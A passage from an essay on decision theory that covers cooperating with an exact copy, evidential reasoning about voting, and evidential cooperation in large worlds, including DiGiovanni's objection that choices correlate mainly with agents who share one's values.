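Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to keep the thousand. Unless something malfunctions, you and your copy will make the same choice, so you will receive either a million or a thousand. He imagines that you each have a whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours will also appear on the copy's, however far away the copy is. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail, because the copy would think of every trick at the same moment you did. In his view, you control what the copy does, even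 though no signal passes between you.

The objections that weakened the voter's argument don't work here. The correlation is perfect, as it was with the blackmail letter, so your choice is still evidence about the copy's even after you notice your own inclination or learn how a thousand other players chose. Your reasons can't be unusual in the relevant sense, because the copy has them too.

A causalist doesn't gain a reason to cooperate by supposing that she doesn't know which of the two copies she is. That doubt mattered in Neal's simulation case only because the simulated person cared about the real chooser, and Carlsmith's copies care only about themselves. Whichever copy she is, she ends up a thousand dollars richer if she keeps the thousand.

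Real people don't have exact copies. Carlsmith thinks you should also cooperate if the copying introduced small errors, or if you are wearing a blue hat and the other player a red one, provided your choices remain closely correlated. How closely depends on the stakes. If you can send *b* or keep *c*, and the other player does the same as you with probability *r*, then EDT recommends sending if:

*r* is greater than 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*)

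If you could send $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, *r* would have to be only slightly above one half, as in Newcomb's problem. If you could send $3 or keep $1, *r* would have to be above two thirds, which is a lot to expect of a stranger.

Carlsmith admits that the case for cooperating feels strongest when the other player will match whatever you do, whatever your reason for doing it. A voter's resemblance to other voters doesn't guarantee such matching. If she decided by tossing a coin, the choices of millions of other supporters wouldn't match the result. Her choice is correlated with theirs only as long as she decides the way they do, and thinking about it so hard puts that in doubt.

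### Abstainers on the winning side

Neal argues that the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election are closer to his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which a single prediction covers all of Toronto. He thinks you should take both boxes in that version, and that you likewise should neither cooperate nor vote. He adds that this follows from the assumptions philosophers usually make about such cases, which leave out most people's actual motives.

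Suppose each supporter of Party A gains 1,000 if the party wins and loses 10 by voting. If the party wins, its voters end up with 990 and its abstainers with 1,000. If it loses, they end up with −10 and 0 respectively. Either way, the abstainers do better than the voters on their own side, like the two-boxers in Toronto.

Over many elections, voters will be on the winning side more often than abstainers. But as in the comparison of many cities, this looks like luck. Voters more often have allies who are keen to vote, and abstainers with such allies win too.

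The impersonal case models an election well, but not two machines running the same program. In Toronto, some people took both boxes while most of the city took one, and every winning party has supporters who stayed at home. But nobody has ever kept the thousand dollars while their exact copy sent a million. The causalist can still say that you would have been better off keeping the thousand, but she is comparing your result with one that can't happen, the same difficulty she had with Ahmed's bet on the past. So someone could reasonably cooperate with an exact copy and still refuse to treat an ordinary vote as a sign of thousands of others.

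Neal's conclusion also leaves plenty of reasons to vote. A person may enjoy voting, or want to show her children that it matters. She may also care about other people. If a victory for the better party is worth $10 to each of the 12 million people in the invented state, then a 1 in 400,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $300, which is probably enough to justify the trouble of voting. These are all causal reasons, so a causalist can act on them without believing that anyone else will do the same.

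### Cooperating with distant strangers

Some people extend the argument for cooperating with a copy to distant civilisations. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* combines the argument with the idea from modern physics that the universe is probably vast, or one of many. If so, there may be other civilisations whose members decide as we do but value different things. We will never meet or communicate with them, but if we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account. Oesterheld calls this kind of cooperation *superrationality*, a name borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, but it is now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL.

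ECL appeals to people who want certain things to exist, or certain kinds of suffering not to exist, anywhere. A distant civilisation can't do anything for people who care only about their own lives, so they have nothing to gain from ECL.

Suppose you want there to be forests, and the inhabitants of a distant planet want there to be concert halls. Each planet can produce ten of the thing its inhabitants want, or seven of each. If both planets compromise, there will be fourteen forests, but if each produces only what its inhabitants want, there will be ten. Let *r* be the probability that the other planet makes the same choice as yours. The expected number of forests is 7 + 7*r* if you compromise and 10 + 7(1 − *r*) if you don't, so compromising is better news if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

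That condition is demanding for strangers you know nothing about, but with many planets, each one can resemble you much less. Suppose a thousand planets want concert halls, and your compromise makes each of them only one percentage point more likely to compromise. You can expect ten more compromises, which means seventy more forests, and you give up only three. Defenders of ECL use this reasoning to answer critics who say that our choices can hardly be evidence about aliens. Even if your choice is only weak evidence about each agent, it can be evidence of a large difference across many agents, as it was with 4 million voters, as long as the correlations with different agents are at least partly independent.

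The example assumes that everyone knows what the others want and what would count as a fair compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, drops both assumptions. He treats the problem as bargaining among agents who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances and must settle on the same compromise without communicating.

### Whether the correlation follows one's values

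DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, models how agents decide and argues that their choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can guide what humans and early AIs do, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

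The planets example shows why this would matter. Besides the thousand planets that want concert halls, suppose a thousand others want forests, as you do. If your compromise is a sign that they are compromising too, that is bad news, because each of them then grows three fewer forests. If your compromise makes it one percentage point more likely that each planet compromises, you can expect 70 more forests from the planets that want concert halls, 30 fewer from the others that want forests, and 3 fewer from your own, for a net gain of 37.

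Now suppose your choice provides a tenth as much evidence about planets with different values, so that it makes each of them only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to compromise. You can expect seven more forests from them, but you still lose 33, for a net loss of 26. An evidentialist should then follow her own values rather than compromise, because she takes the correlation seriously.

Adding more planets wouldn't by itself justify the compromise. With a million of each kind, the loss of your own three forests would be negligible, but the gains and the other losses would grow in the same proportion. Compromising would still be worthwhile only if your choice was at least 3/7 as strong a sign about agents who want concert halls as about agents who want forests. So the point that weak signs add up answers the complaint that we resemble aliens too little, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's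 objection.

Defenders have another answer, originally developed to address the worry that distant agents have quite different options from ours. They suggest that each agent could first make a more abstract choice: whether to commit from now on to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. That choice looks much the same to someone who wants forests as to someone who wants concert halls. If their decisions depend mainly on how they reason about cooperation, those decisions could be nearly as strongly correlated as those of two people who both want forests.

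It isn't clear that people can commit to serving everyone's values. Suppose you resolve today to do so, and next year you could build a concert hall by clearing a forest. When you decide, you will have reasons particular to that situation, and your choice will be evidence of what others do in similar situations. It may not be further evidence about who made the resolution. You could instead try to change your own values, for instance by living among people who love concerts. But the more specific the plan, the fewer distant agents face the same choice.

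The strength of the objection depends on how agents make decisions. An agent who asks "what would get me the most of what I want?" seems likely to be swayed by different considerations if it wants different things, while one who asks "what should any of us do?" might not be. Nobody has data about distant civilisations, so anyone reasoning about them is in a weaker position than the voter in the first row of the table, who knew no one's choice but could at least regard herself as a typical member of her party.

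DiGiovanni's objection doesn't rest on causal decision theory. He shares the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy, and he points out that EDT could support that choice, but he denies that the intuition shows people should think of themselves as algorithms. When he imagines using EDT, he asks what to expect given his decision and everything else he knows, including his own reasoning about the decision. This approach, which he takes from the tickle defence, leaves the exact copy's choice as predictable as before. But it could further weaken the evidence about distant agents, because someone who has noticed why she favours a compromise may learn little more about them by making it. In a later note, DiGiovanni says that his objection "basically holds up", but that he considers other questions more important.
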